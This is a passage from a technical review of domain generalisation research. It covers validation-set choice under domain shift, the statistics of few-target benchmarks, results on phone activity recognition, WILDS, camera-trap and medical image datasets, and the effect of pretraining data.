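Several proposals need no domain labels. In *Clustering-Based Validation Splits for Model Selection under Domain Shift*, Napoli and White (2024) divide the pooled data into training and validation parts that differ as much as possible. They measure the difference by maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two samples, and show that maximising it amounts to a form of k-means clustering. The developer can still control the size and class mix of both parts. In their experiments, this split consistently beat other ways of splitting the data.

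*Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization* (2024) describes a validation set made by applying many transformations to source images. Using this set instead of an ordinary validation set to choose between methods gave a relative improvement in accuracy of 15.4%, but the improvement was only 1.6% for choosing a learning rate.

Other researchers divide the validation set into groups, often using a biased model, much as EIIL divides the training set. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (2022) assigns each validation example to the nearest group inferred in training. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) applies EIIL to the validation set, divides each group by class and selects models by their lowest accuracy on any of the resulting groups. *Discovering environments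 with XRM* (2023) infers groups for both training and validation examples.

Choosing settings is part of learning from the pooled data, so Lin and colleagues' theorem applies here too. A validation set inferred from that data can reveal a spurious cue only under an assumption about which cue is spurious. On MCOLOR, where colour is the stable feature, dividing the validation set by whether colour matches the class would favour classifiers that rely on shape, and these would fail on the target.

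### A test on new datasets

Removing Colored MNIST from the average weakens the case against leave-one-domain-out selection but is not evidence for it. In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) tested whether held-out source domains help in practice, using 64 candidate settings for each target. After trying all 64 on each of the eight targets in VLCS and OfficeHome, Zaveri designed the following rule.

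1. Keep the 16 settings with the highest pooled validation accuracy.
2. For each, hold out every source in turn and compute the mean accuracy on the held-out sources minus the standard deviation across them.
3. Choose the setting with the highest result.

Zaveri settled on this rule before training any models on two further datasets, Terra Incognita and SVIRO, which shows the interiors of ten car models. Across the 14 targets in these datasets, the rule raised balanced accuracy (the average of the per-class accuracies) by 0.097 points compared with pooled validation, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to +0.960. Accuracy rose on five targets and fell on nine, with one camera location gaining 2.7 points and one car model losing 4.3. In all 14 cases, the settings chosen by the rule scored higher on the held-out sources than those chosen by pooled validation, so a better score on held-out sources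 did not reliably mean better accuracy on the target.

On the first eight targets, which have complete results, the setting chosen by pooled validation fell an average of 0.9 points short of the best of the 64 settings. The setting with the highest mean accuracy on held-out sources fell 2.1 points short.

Zaveri suggests several explanations. Each selection network trains on one source fewer than the final network, so the best settings for the two may differ. Held-out sources may also differ from each other in ways unlike the shift to the target. The rule also takes more computation, since with three sources each setting needs three selection networks instead of one. The experiments used one small pretrained network and only 200 training steps, so other set-ups might give different results. On this evidence, though, a developer who lacks domain labels loses little by being unable to hold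 out a source.

### One setting for several targets

The usual test uses a separate network for each target domain, and each network may have its own settings, whereas a deployed model has a single set of settings and may face several new domains. Yu and colleagues point out that separate settings also increase the risk that information about the target leaks into the results, because a network is easier to tune to one target than to several.

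They measured this with DomainNet and NICO++. NICO++ has 88,866 photographs in 60 classes, and its six domains are contexts such as grass or water. They divided the six domains of each dataset into two groups of three, trained on one group and tested on the other. The oracle advantage is the accuracy from settings chosen on the targets minus the accuracy from settings chosen on source data. The table shows how this advantage changes when one setting must be used for one, two or three targets.

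| Targets | One target per setting | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: quick drawings, real photographs, sketches | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clipart, infographics, paintings | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim light | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

The average advantage falls from 0.66 points to 0.35. Some fall is expected, since a shared setting can never beat the best setting for each target. On quick drawings, the setting shared by three targets did worse than the one chosen on source data (10.81% against 11.09%), because it mainly suited the photographs.

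Advantages of this size matter because methods differ so little. In DomainBed's first version, CORAL beat pooled training on DomainNet by 0.6 points. If a researcher tuned a new method on the target domain and the baseline on the source domains, the difference in tuning alone could produce a lead that large.

Giving each fold its own settings does less harm if researchers choose them on source data alone, since a developer with the same sources could make the same choice. But Yu and colleagues note that researchers can still use target results when deciding which range of settings to search. For their own rankings on DomainNet and NICO++, they hold out two domains at a time and use one setting for both, so the network trains on four domains instead of five. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026), a comparison on phone sensor data, reports one configuration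 chosen on source data because the researchers consider this closer to deployment.

### Few targets and shared training data

With four target domains, an exact two-sided sign-flip test cannot give a p-value below 0.125. The test uses the difference in accuracy between two methods on each target. If neither method were better, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative, so the test lists every combination of signs and counts how many give an average at least as far from zero as the observed one. Four targets give 2⁴ = 16 combinations. If one method wins on all four, only the all-positive and all-negative combinations are that extreme, so the p-value is 2/16 = 0.125.

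| Targets | Sign combinations | Smallest possible p-value | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.25 | Colored MNIST |
| 4 | 16 | 0.125 | PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, Terra Incognita |
| 6 | 64 | 0.031 | DomainNet |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.002 | SVIRO |

No result on PACS alone can therefore reach the conventional 0.05 threshold in this test. Results on six targets can, but only if all six differences have the same sign. If even the smallest difference has the opposite sign, the p-value is at least 4/64 = 0.0625.

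The folds also share training data. In PACS, any two folds have two of their three source domains in common, and each fold's target is a source in the other three. An unusual set of cartoons would therefore affect all four results, so the folds provide less information than four independent experiments would.

Repeating each run with new random seeds does not add targets. In *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature-Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization*, Gupta and Sethi (2026) tested a method that divides the features of each source domain by a learned number during training. They ran six versions of the training on four datasets, with four targets per dataset and four seeds, for a total of 384 runs. Each comparison of two versions gives 16 differences per dataset, one for each combination of target and seed. Treating these as independent would lower the smallest possible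 p-value from 0.125 to about 0.00003, although the dataset would still have only four targets. Gupta and Sethi therefore average over the seeds first, so each dataset contributes four results. For conclusions across datasets, they also average over the targets and use the four dataset means.

| Dataset | Full method minus pooled training | Separate number per source minus one shared number |
|---|---|---|
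| PACS | −1.01 | −0.27 |
| VLCS | −0.77 | −0.39 |
| OfficeHome | −1.69 | +0.19 |
| Terra Incognita | −2.96 | −0.05 |
| Mean | −1.61 | −0.13 |

The full method did worse than pooled training on all four datasets, but the exact p-value is 0.125, or 0.250 after correcting for two comparisons, so Gupta and Sethi do not claim a difference. With only four datasets, no result could have been significant in this test. The consistent losses do provide weak evidence against the method, and a t-based interval, from −3.17 to −0.04, narrowly excludes zero.

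Failing to find a difference between two methods does not show that they perform equally, so Gupta and Sethi ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference is smaller than a margin of practical importance. They set the margin at one point. The comparison between learning a separate number for each source and learning one shared number passed, with a 90% interval from −0.43 to +0.17 and a p-value of 0.003. They could therefore claim that separate numbers have no practical benefit on average over these four datasets. The claim does not extend to any single dataset, and it depends on using the checkpoint with the best source validation accuracy. With the last checkpoint, the interval widened to between −1.13 and +0.50 and the test failed. They also set the margin after seeing their first results.

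Researchers still often judge significance by the variation across seeds. Dong and colleagues compare the differences between methods on HAC with the variation over three seeds, and conclude that the order of the top three specialised methods is not reliable. That comparison can show whether a ranking would hold in another run on the same targets, but not whether it would hold in a new domain, and HAC has only three domains.

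Zaveri trained each chosen setting with five seeds, which gave 70 results for each rule on the 14 new targets, but treated the sample size as 14. The comparisons were unstable, since the better of the two settings changed from one seed to another on 11 of the 14 targets.

Zaveri's interval extends about 0.8 points on either side of its centre. The width of such intervals is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of targets. CORAL's lead in DomainBed is 0.3 points on the six datasets without Colored MNIST. If differences between methods vary as much as differences between selection rules, narrowing the interval to 0.3 points on either side would take roughly 14 × (0.82 / 0.3)² ≈ 105 targets.

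### Which domains the benchmark contains

The builders of a benchmark decide which domains can be targets and which sources go with them. Salaudeen and Koyejo added a fourth domain to Colored MNIST, in which colour matches the class 20% of the time. The sources for the reversed target then match at 90%, 80% and 20%, an average of 63%. Shape matches the class 75% of the time, so it is now a better guide than colour even in the pooled sources. Worst-domain accuracy moved much closer to the median, and the standard deviation across domains fell to single digits, although the task in the reversed domain was the same and only its sources had changed.

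The usual folds also train classifiers on several varied domains. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization*, train on one domain and test on all the others. With a single source, pooled training is just ordinary training. On PACS with a ResNet-18, it averaged 65.4% when the source was paintings, 64.2% when it was cartoons, 34.2% for sketches and 33.7% for photographs, which gives an average of 49.3%. With three sources and the same type of network, pooled training scored 78.7% in Matsuura and Harada's study and 80.9% in Zhang and colleagues' study. The training set-ups differ, but a gap of about 30 points is too large for that to be the main cause. Every PACS fold includes paintings or cartoons among its sources, so the usual test never measures how a classifier does without either.

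On OfficeHome, Xu and colleagues report results for one and three source domains, with a ResNet-50 in both cases. Their method, PAPT, uses an image generator to create training pictures in new styles.

| Method | One source | Three sources |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 54.5 | 66.5 |
| CORAL | 54.5 | 68.7 |
| MixStyle | 39.0 | 60.4 |
| PAPT | 62.0 | 71.2 |

Pooled training loses 12 points when it has one source instead of three. CORAL aligns the features of different sources, so with only one it has nothing to align. It then matches pooled training exactly, on every source, and loses the 2.2-point lead it has with three. MixStyle trails pooled training by 6.1 points with three sources and 15.5 with one. PAPT's lead over pooled training grows from 4.7 points with three sources to 7.5 with one, as one would expect of a method that supplies missing variety. A benchmark with varied sources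 can therefore make a method that adds variety look less useful than it would be to a developer with only one source.

Three sources usually contain more images than one, so part of the 12-point gap may come from the amount of data. *REVELIO* (2025), a study of estimating the load that a task puts on a person, separates the effect of data quantity from that of having several domains. The researchers trained a model on several source domains but cut the training set to the size of a single source. This model significantly beat the best single source in only one of eight comparisons, and was significantly worse when driving was the target. Restoring the full amount of data changed the score by only 0.004 on average. Training on several sources still protects against a bad choice, because a developer could not have known in advance which single source would be best.

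### A protocol for the test

1. State which steps use domain labels. For a method meant for unlabelled pools, draw the training batches and the validation set at random from the pool, and do the same for the pooled baseline.
2. Develop the selection rule and the range of settings on some datasets, then fix both before looking at any target in the others. Report oracle results separately, and keep Colored MNIST out of the overall average.
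3. If a dataset has six or more domains, hold out at least two at a time and use one setting for all of them.
4. Average over seeds within each target, publish the difference for every target, and treat targets as the unit of analysis. Give the smallest p-value that the number of targets allows. Before claiming that two methods perform equally, set a margin in advance and run an equivalence test.
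5. Test with one source as well as several, at matched training-set sizes, and identify any fold whose target reverses a relation that all its sources share.

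## New sensors, users and sites

Researchers chose or built the domains in PACS, VLCS and Colored MNIST, but data from phones, cameras and hospitals contains domains because of how it was collected. For instance, people carry their phones in different pockets, and laboratories stain tissue differently. Testing a classifier on held-out users, cameras or hospitals shows how much accuracy it loses on a new source and, with enough users or cameras, how often the loss is severe. It seldom shows the cause, because a new hospital may differ from the old ones in its stain, scanner and patients, and any of these could lower accuracy.

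Finding the cause of a performance gap requires either data in which only one factor changes or an experiment that alters one factor. According to *WILDS*, earlier work on a variant of the Camelyon17 tissue-slide dataset trained on images with altered stain colours, and this closed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals. That is good evidence that staining caused most of the gap.

Collected data can also give a misleading idea of how common failures are. *WILDS* includes only datasets in which the shift caused a large drop in performance. It leaves out several real shifts that did little harm, including some between users, product categories and time periods in Amazon and Yelp reviews. It also leaves out New York police records, where the task was to predict whether a stopped pedestrian had a weapon. Performance there varied greatly between locations and racial groups, but training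 only on the worst-affected groups did not improve their results, so the paper attributes the variation to noisier data rather than the shift. The benchmark's ten datasets therefore show how large failures can be, but not what share of real shifts cause them.

### Activity recognition from phone sensors

The largest controlled test on phones is *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, which Otávio Napoli and Edson Borin released in September 2026. Their classifiers recognise activities such as walking, sitting and climbing stairs from a phone's accelerometer and gyroscope. Each sensor records three axes 20 times a second, so a three-second example contains 360 numbers (6 channels × 60 readings).

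Napoli and Borin ran two leave-one-domain-out tests.

- **New dataset.** The six domains are KuHAR, UCI-HAR, MotionSense, WISDM and two parts of a collection called RealWorld, one with the phone on the thigh and one with it at the waist. People, phones and recording procedures can all change at once.
- **New position.** The four domains are the shin, thigh, waist and upper arm in RealWorld. The people, the device and the procedure stay the same, so only the position changes.

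The experiments combined 13 training objectives (pooled training and 12 alternatives) with five ways of setting the initial weights, four versions of the architecture and four types of network. Running these combinations with different settings, targets and three random seeds took 410,400 training runs. Within each source domain, the people in the validation data did not appear in the training data. The position test does not measure performance on new people, however, because the target includes people whose movements at other positions are in the training data.

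### How separable two domains are

Napoli and Borin measured how much two domains differ by training a classifier to tell them apart.

1. Convert each three-second example into frequencies with a Fourier transform.
2. Take equal numbers of examples from the two domains.
3. Train a logistic regression to predict which domain an example came from, and measure its accuracy a on examples left out of its training.
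4. Report max(0, 2a − 1).

The result is 0 if the classifier can only guess (a = 50%) and 1 if it always identifies the right domain. The measure is a rescaled version of the proxy A-distance, a standard tool in domain adaptation research. The table gives averages over the 28 pairs of the eight domains in the two tests. The last column converts the measure back into accuracy.

| What differs between the two domains | Pairs | Separability | Accuracy of the domain classifier |
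|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | 6 | 0.912 | 96% |
| Dataset only, with position roughly the same | 4 | 0.781 | 89% |
| Dataset and position | 18 | 0.876 | 94% |

Moving the phone on the body therefore changed the signals more than switching to different people, phones and procedures. The evidence for this ranking is limited, because only four pairs of domains differ in dataset alone, and all six that differ in position alone come from one dataset. Domains that differed in both position and dataset were slightly easier to confuse than domains that differed in position alone, so the two effects are not additive.

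*HAROOD* gives a second comparison on DSADS, one of its datasets, in which eight people wear sensors at five places on the body. When the researchers scaled the signals to a fixed range, the maximum mean discrepancy was 0.73 between positions and 0.29 between groups of people. When they standardised the signals by mean and standard deviation instead, the two values were almost equal (0.027 and 0.025). The earth mover's distance was larger between people than between positions under both scalings. The position examples also have fewer channels, which affects the distances. Which shift looks larger therefore depends on the measure and on how researchers prepare the data.

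Separability also describes only the inputs. A constant hum in one sensor can make two domains easy to tell apart even if it is unrelated to the activity. In the phone data, the test on new positions was both more separable and harder than the test on new datasets. Pooled training averaged about 48% on new positions and 68% on new datasets, while guessing among the six activities would give about 17%. But the position test has fewer source domains (three instead of five), all from one collection, so the position shift may not account for the whole difference.

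### Results against pooled training

When Napoli and Borin changed only the training objective and chose the settings on source data, no alternative was significantly better than pooled training in either test, and several were significantly worse on new datasets. ERM++, the improved version of pooled training described earlier, came closest, with a gain of 0.8 points on new datasets.

The next table covers every setting tried, not just the selected ones, so it shows how risky each objective is for a developer who cannot tune it well. Differences from pooled training are in percentage points.

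| Objective | Domain labels in the loss | New dataset | New position | Runs that beat pooled training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM++ | No | −0.8 | +1.1 | 52.9% |
| RSC | No | −3.8 | −0.3 | 39.0% |
| Fish (aligns the gradients of different domains) | Yes | −1.8 | +1.4 | 45.9% |
| CORAL | Yes | −2.0 | 0.0 | 40.6% |
| GroupDRO | Yes | −1.6 | +0.4 | 39.9% |
| VREx (penalises differences in loss between domains) | Yes | −7.0 | −1.0 | 33.6% |

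Changes to the network helped more than changes to the training objective. The best was Dynamic Domain Generalization (DDG), which combines several sets of convolution filters in proportions that depend on the input. It raised average accuracy on new datasets by 1.4 points. MixStyle, which improved accuracy on unseen image styles, lowered it by 1.9 points. This may be because the mean and spread of a motion signal help to distinguish activities, whereas those of an image channel mostly reflect style.

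Combining methods raised accuracy further. On new datasets, ERM++ with DDG reached 70.5%, a gain of 2.9 points. On new positions, the best result was 52.5%, a gain of 4.9 points, from ERM++ with DDG after pretraining on the source data without activity labels. None of these components uses domain labels in its loss, but Napoli and Borin still used the labels to draw equal numbers of examples from each source domain in every training batch, even for pooled training, and to average validation accuracy over the sources.

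The best combinations probably look better than they are, because they were picked from 260 by their target accuracy. The number that beat pooled training is a more reliable guide, and it was 49 of the other 259 on new datasets and 229 on new positions. A developer who expects new phone positions therefore has a good chance of gaining from some change to the training, but one who expects a new dataset has to choose the change carefully.

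The gains also depended on the network. A transformer had the lowest baseline on new datasets, at 63.0%, and rose to 72.5% with ERM++ and DDG. The network with the highest baseline rose from 70.8% to only 73.0% with its best combination. Much of the average improvement on new datasets therefore came from raising a weak network to the level of the others.

### The activities that fail

For each network and target, Napoli and Borin compared the errors of the best combination with those of pooled training. Pooled training made many of its avoidable errors on walking, running and stairs. The best combinations correctly recognised 11.0 percentage points more of the walking-downstairs examples and 7.5 points more of the walking-upstairs examples. They mistook walking for running 7.6 points less often and walking downstairs for running 6.9 points less often. Changes for sitting and standing were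 generally smaller.

This pattern fits the shift in phone position. When a person sits or stands, a phone records little movement wherever it is on the body. When the person walks, a phone on the shin swings much more than one at the waist, so a vigorous signal could mean running at one position and walking at another. For each method, the comparison uses the random seed with the highest target accuracy, which is suitable for studying errors but not for estimating the improvement in use.

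Average accuracy can hide failures on individual activities. A classifier that recognises sitting and standing well can have a reasonable average and still be useless for counting stairs. *HAROOD* found similar differences on muscle signals, where pooled training and a method called LAG each did well on different gestures.

### Gains that source data cannot find

Napoli and Borin saved a checkpoint every 100 steps during 10,000 steps of training. They compared the checkpoint that was most accurate on source validation data with the one an oracle would choose, which is the most accurate on the target. The table gives the average gain over pooled training, in points, for the ten best combinations with one, two or three components changed (objective, initial weights or architecture).

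| Components changed | New dataset, source selection | New dataset, oracle | New position, source selection | New position, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.82 | 1.42 | 1.38 | 3.35 |
| Two | 2.53 | 3.53 | 2.14 | 6.48 |
| Three | 2.31 | 4.31 | 2.00 | 7.61 |

With all three components changed, selecting networks on source data recovered about 53% of the gain from oracle selection on new datasets and 26% on new positions. Changing the third component lowered the gain under source selection but raised it under oracle selection. Training therefore produced networks that worked better on the target, but selecting on source data did not find them.

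Source validation tended to choose later checkpoints than the oracle did. For one network, TS2Vec, it stopped after 4,700 steps on average and the oracle after 3,500. Accuracy on the sources can keep rising after accuracy on the target starts to fall, because the network continues to learn details that only the sources share. The accuracy lost through source selection is probably smaller than the gap to the oracle suggests, because the oracle picks the best of 100 checkpoints using the same data that then scores them, so part of its advantage is luck.

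The loss was smaller in *HAROOD*, where oracle selection added nearly two points, and the ranking of methods stayed largely the same.

### New people

An activity recogniser usually has to work for people who are not in its training data. Napoli and Borin cite studies in which performance fell by up to about 40% on unseen users or datasets. A random split of the examples hides this drop, because windows of the same person's data end up in both the training and test sets, and the classifier can score well by recognising that person's gait.

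*HAROOD* tests classifiers on new people by holding out groups of participants. DSADS has eight people in four pairs, UCI-HAR has 30 people in five groups, and a muscle-signal dataset has 36 people in four groups of nine. The benchmark also tests on new body positions, new datasets and later periods of the same recordings. It covers 16 methods and two types of network, with 88,320 trained networks in total.

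No method was best throughout. CORAL did best on unseen people in DSADS, URM (which encourages evenly spread features) on unseen people in UCI-HAR, and plain pooled training on unseen positions. ERM++ ranked first overall with a convolutional network but 14th with a transformer. LAG and ANDMask rose from 12th and 14th with the convolutional network to the top three with the transformer. On muscle signals from a later period, lengthening the window from 100 to 500 readings raised VREx's accuracy from 62.7% to 76.1% but lowered Mixup's from 73.9% to 66.3%. The choice of network or window can therefore matter more than the choice of method.

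A stricter version leaves out one user at a time, which would give eight folds on DSADS instead of four, and 36 on the muscle signals. More folds allow a firmer comparison of methods. With eight targets, the smallest p-value in the sign-flip test is 2/256, or about 0.008, compared with 0.125 for four. Each network also trains on almost everyone, as the final product would. The results also show which individuals the classifier fails, whereas a held-out group of nine can have a good average even if the classifier is useless for one of them.

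The accuracy for a single person is noisy because it comes from few examples, and any two folds share nearly all their training data. The test also requires a user identifier for every example, so a company that has deleted its identifiers has to collect a small labelled sample from new users instead.

### Product reviewers

The review dataset in *WILDS* has enough users to show how accuracy varies between them. The classifier reads an Amazon review and predicts its rating from one to five stars. It trains on 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people and is tested on 75 reviews from each of 1,334 others. The table gives results for this dataset and two others from *WILDS*. The in-domain column is for new data from the training reviewers, cameras or hospitals, and the other columns are for unseen ones.

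| Dataset | Measure | Pooled training, in-domain | Pooled training, unseen | CORAL, unseen | IRM, unseen | GroupDRO, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | Accuracy at the 10th percentile of reviewers | 57.3 | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| iWildCam (camera traps) | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 (hospitals) | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |

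Average accuracy for unseen reviewers was 71.9%, but individual accuracies ranged from 12% to 100%, and the 10th percentile was 53.8%. The main results table in *WILDS* presents the 18.1-point difference between the average and the 10th percentile as the gap between in-domain and out-of-domain performance. The difference was almost as large for reviewers in the training data, at 17.4 points (74.7% on average and 57.3% at the 10th percentile), so most of it is not due to reviewers being unseen. Moving to new reviewers lowered average accuracy by 2.8 points and 10th-percentile accuracy by 3.5.

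Chance explains 6.5 points of the 18.1-point spread. If the classifier were equally accurate for everyone, scores based on 75 reviews would still vary, and the 10th percentile would be 65.4%. The other 11.6 points reflect real differences between reviewers, some of whom may write text that reveals little about their rating. More training data from other people would not help with such reviewers, but a few of their own past reviews might. Zhu and colleagues got a small gain by giving the classifier 20 other reviews by the same person, which is consistent with this.

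### Hospitals

Camelyon17 shows how unstable results on a single unseen site can be. *WILDS* reports results for the same network trained ten times with the same settings and different random seeds. Accuracy on the test hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. On the validation hospital, the average was 84.9% and the standard deviation 3.1 points, partly because each run was stopped at the checkpoint that did best there. A developer who tested only on the validation hospital would have expected accuracy to fall about eight points from the 93.2% on the source hospitals, but it fell 23 points on the test hospital.

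The researchers tested on the hospital whose images looked most distinctive, so the drop is closer to a bad case than to a typical one. The dataset's 450,000 images all come from 50 slides, ten per hospital. Images from one slide share a patient and a staining session, so they provide less information than the same number of independent images would.

In one experiment, moving one of the test hospital's ten labelled slides into the training data raised accuracy on the other nine from 71.0% to 82.9%. That recovered about half of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the unfamiliar hospital's slides were not simply harder to classify. The three specialised methods in the table all did worse than pooled training, so a hospital that can label one slide would gain more from doing so than from using any of them.

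These figures come from networks trained from scratch. Galstyan and colleagues got much better results on the same hospital with frozen ImageNet features.

### Camera traps

A camera trap is a fixed camera that takes pictures when an animal triggers its sensor. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) introduced a test of generalisation using images from twenty of these cameras. Classifiers trained on images from a few locations did poorly at new ones, and classification suffered more than detection (finding the animal in the picture). Four of the locations make up the Terra Incognita benchmark in DomainBed, where a classifier trained on pooled data got only 47% of the images right.

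The iWildCam dataset in *WILDS* is much larger, with 203,029 images of 182 classes from 323 cameras. The training set covers 243 cameras and the test set 48 others. The main measure is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for all species, which gives a rare species as much weight as a common one. A species' F1 score combines the share of its images that the classifier finds with the share of predictions for that species that are right.

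The size of the measured failure depends heavily on the metric. Macro F1 fell from 47.0 at familiar cameras to 31.0 at new ones, but average accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%. About a third of the images are empty, and common classes dominate the average, so a classifier can keep its average accuracy while failing to recognise many of the rare species that ecologists most want to monitor.

The light, the angle, the vegetation and the mix of animals all change with the camera. A classifier can come to associate a camera's background with its usual animals, like the water with the ducks in the earlier example. *WILDS* tested whether unequal class frequencies were to blame by giving every class equal weight in training, but macro F1 on new cameras fell to 26.2.

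Cropping the picture to the animal addresses the background more directly. *WILDS* deliberately omits this step from its baselines, although it notes that cropping usually improves classification. In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) proposed a general animal detector followed by a classifier trained on a small set of labelled images from the new region. They attribute what they call catastrophic drops in new regions to unfamiliar backgrounds and to species absent from training. No domain generalisation method can name a species missing from its list of classes, so part of a regional failure lies outside the problem as researchers usually define it.

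*WildIng* (2026) studies the shift between cameras on the African savanna and the Terra Incognita cameras in the southwestern United States. The African set has 46 classes and the American set has 16. The habitat, the animals and probably the cameras differ, so a drop in performance between the two sets measures the combined effect of these differences.

### Medical images as a mixture of unlabelled domains

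Medical collections often lack usable domain labels, and specialists may disagree about what the domains are. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt-driven Latent Domain Generalization for Medical Image Classification*, therefore infer the domains by clustering, much as Matsuura and Harada did for image styles. Their method, PLDG, uses a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

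1. Train the network for a few epochs and take a summary of each image from its first block, where style is more prominent than class.
2. Group the summaries with k-means, once, and use the clusters as pseudo-domains.
3. Learn a separate set of extra input vectors, called a prompt, for each pseudo-domain. The prompts share some of their parameters, and the training also blends images from different clusters to limit the harm from wrong assignments.
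4. For a new image, use a weighted mixture of the prompts. A small network chooses the weights.

The table compares PLDG with EPVT, an earlier version that uses domain labels. The melanoma figures are areas under the ROC curve, meaning the probability that the classifier rates a random melanoma as more suspicious than a random harmless spot. The other figures are accuracies.

| Task | Pooled training | Matsuura and Harada's method | PLDG | EPVT, with domain labels |
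|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, four unseen collections | 78.2 | 79.7 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Diabetic eye disease, four collections in turn | 65.9 | 63.6 | 67.6 | 66.5 |
| Tumour tissue, Camelyon17 test hospital | 73.1 | 70.2 | 84.3 | 86.4 |

Clusters did nearly as well as domain labels on two tasks and better on the third, which used eye images. Yan and colleagues attribute the better result to flaws in the labels. The label for each eye image is the name of its collection, but two of the four collections contain pictures from several types of camera, so the same label can cover different cameras.

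That explanation is plausible, but the difference is only 1.1 points and the paper's table gives no margins of error. On Camelyon17, where accuracy varied by 6.4 points between seeds in *WILDS*, the two-point gap between PLDG and EPVT means little. Matsuura and Harada's method ran on a different network, so its low scores may not reflect the quality of its clusters. The melanoma gain is also uneven, as one collection, PAD, accounted for 14.2 of the 22.1 points gained over the four. PAD contains ordinary clinical photographs, whereas the training images came from a dermatoscope, a magnifier for examining skin, but another collection of clinical photographs gained almost nothing.

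Automatic classifiers assigned the melanoma domain labels by detecting visible artefacts such as hairs, rulers, gel bubbles and dark corners. PLDG performed well even though its clusters agreed poorly with these labels. The clusters seemed to correspond to ink marks, dark corners, dark skin and light skin. Yan and colleagues did not try random clusters, so some of the gain may come from having several prompts, as it seemed to in the prompt-learning experiments on OfficeHome.

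They also tested skin images with an increasingly misleading link between artefacts and diagnosis. Pooled training did better than PLDG when the link was weak, but PLDG did better by 6.1 points when it was strongest. EPVT, which uses accurate labels for the misleading cue, was more robust than PLDG, so those labels still had some value.

### When an identifier makes a good domain label

Many collections without domain labels still record a device number, hospital name or user account for each example. Such an identifier makes a good domain label if all the examples that share it also share the condition that will change when the classifier is used. A camera trap's number usually works because the camera stays in one place with one background. The name of an eye-image collection does not work if the collection mixes cameras. A phone's serial number would be a poor label for activity recognition,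 because the same phone can be in a pocket one day and on an arm the next, and position separated the signals most.

Hospital names are often too coarse as domain labels. *WILDS* cites evidence that the scanner or technician within a single hospital can affect a model significantly. In Camelyon17 the hospital works reasonably well as a label because staining differs mainly between hospitals. The label would work less well for a hospital that had replaced its scanner halfway through the collection.

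A domain defined by an identifier also needs enough examples. The cameras in iWildCam have between 1 and 8,494 images each, with a median of 194. IRM did especially badly there, and *WILDS* suggests that its penalty may be unreliable when calculated from small domains. User accounts often have too few examples as well, so grouping users by age, device or region may work better than treating each user as a domain.

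The identifier may also predict the class. One camera may photograph mostly impala, and a technician may handle mostly the sickest patients. Hiding the domain from the classifier then harms its performance, as it does with unbalanced style clusters. Camelyon17 avoids this problem because its classes are balanced, but ordinary hospital records rarely are.

Even a poor domain label can be essential for splitting the data. *WILDS* keeps all pictures from one camera burst in the same part of the data, and Napoli and Borin do the same with all recordings of one person within a domain. Otherwise near-copies of the training examples would appear in the validation set. A patient number is useful for splitting even if there are too many patients, with too little data each, to use them as training domains.

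A developer can test an identifier before relying on it. The separability measure shows whether the identifier corresponds to any difference in the inputs. Comparing accuracy on held-out identifiers with accuracy on a random split shows whether that difference affects performance. For Amazon reviewers, average accuracy dropped by less than three points, so a method based on reviewer identity could recover little. For hospitals it dropped by 23 points, although a test on another hospital could give a very different figure.

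## Test domains already present in pretraining data

Holding out a hospital or a camera keeps its images out of the source data, but the data used to pretrain the network can still include similar images. Most of the image classifiers described so far started from weights pretrained on ImageNet or on a larger web collection. When photographs are the target in PACS, for example, the network has never trained on the benchmark's photographs, but it has usually trained on more than a million others. This may be one reason photographs are the easiest target.

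Mucsányi and colleagues argue that a developer who uses a pretrained model in effect adds the whole pretraining dataset to the development data. For CLIP, that means hundreds of millions of captioned images.

### Linear probing and fine-tuning

Two common ways to adapt a pretrained network are linear probing, which trains only the last layer, and fine-tuning, which trains the whole network. Linear probing cannot learn new features from the source data, so its accuracy on a target domain depends heavily on what the network learned in pretraining.

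Yu and colleagues compared the two using plain pooled training of a ResNet-50 network pretrained on ImageNet images and their class labels. The table gives accuracy on seven unseen styles. The last column gives each style's Fréchet Inception Distance from ImageNet, which compares the average and spread of two image sets' features in a standard network. A smaller distance means the style looks more like ImageNet.

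| Target | Linear probing | Fine-tuning | Distance from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome, camera photographs | 79.7 | 75.7 | 57 |
| OfficeHome, art | 64.0 | 61.1 | 62 |
| OfficeHome, product pictures | 77.7 | 73.9 | 78 |
| OfficeHome, clipart | 50.3 | 51.1 | 92 |
| PACS, art painting | 71.8 | 86.1 | 128 |
| PACS, cartoon | 53.8 | 80.4 | 149 |
| PACS, sketch | 45.9 | 77.1 | 210 |

Linear probing did better than fine-tuning on OfficeHome as a whole (67.9% against 65.5%), but fine-tuning did much better on PACS (85.3% against 67.3%). The relative advantage of linear probing fell with distance from ImageNet (correlation −0.97 across the seven targets). Dataset size may explain part of this pattern, because fine-tuning usually benefits from more data, and PACS has about 1,400 images per class while OfficeHome has about 240. But this relationship also roughly holds within each dataset.

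Results on other datasets mostly agree. On DomainNet, linear probing beat fine-tuning only on real photographs (61.9% against 59.0%). On four targets of photographs or art, accuracy rose as Yu and colleagues froze more of the network's layers. VLCS fits less well. All its domains are photographs, but linear probing beat fine-tuning by 3.7 points on VOC2007 and trailed it by 8.2 points on LabelMe.

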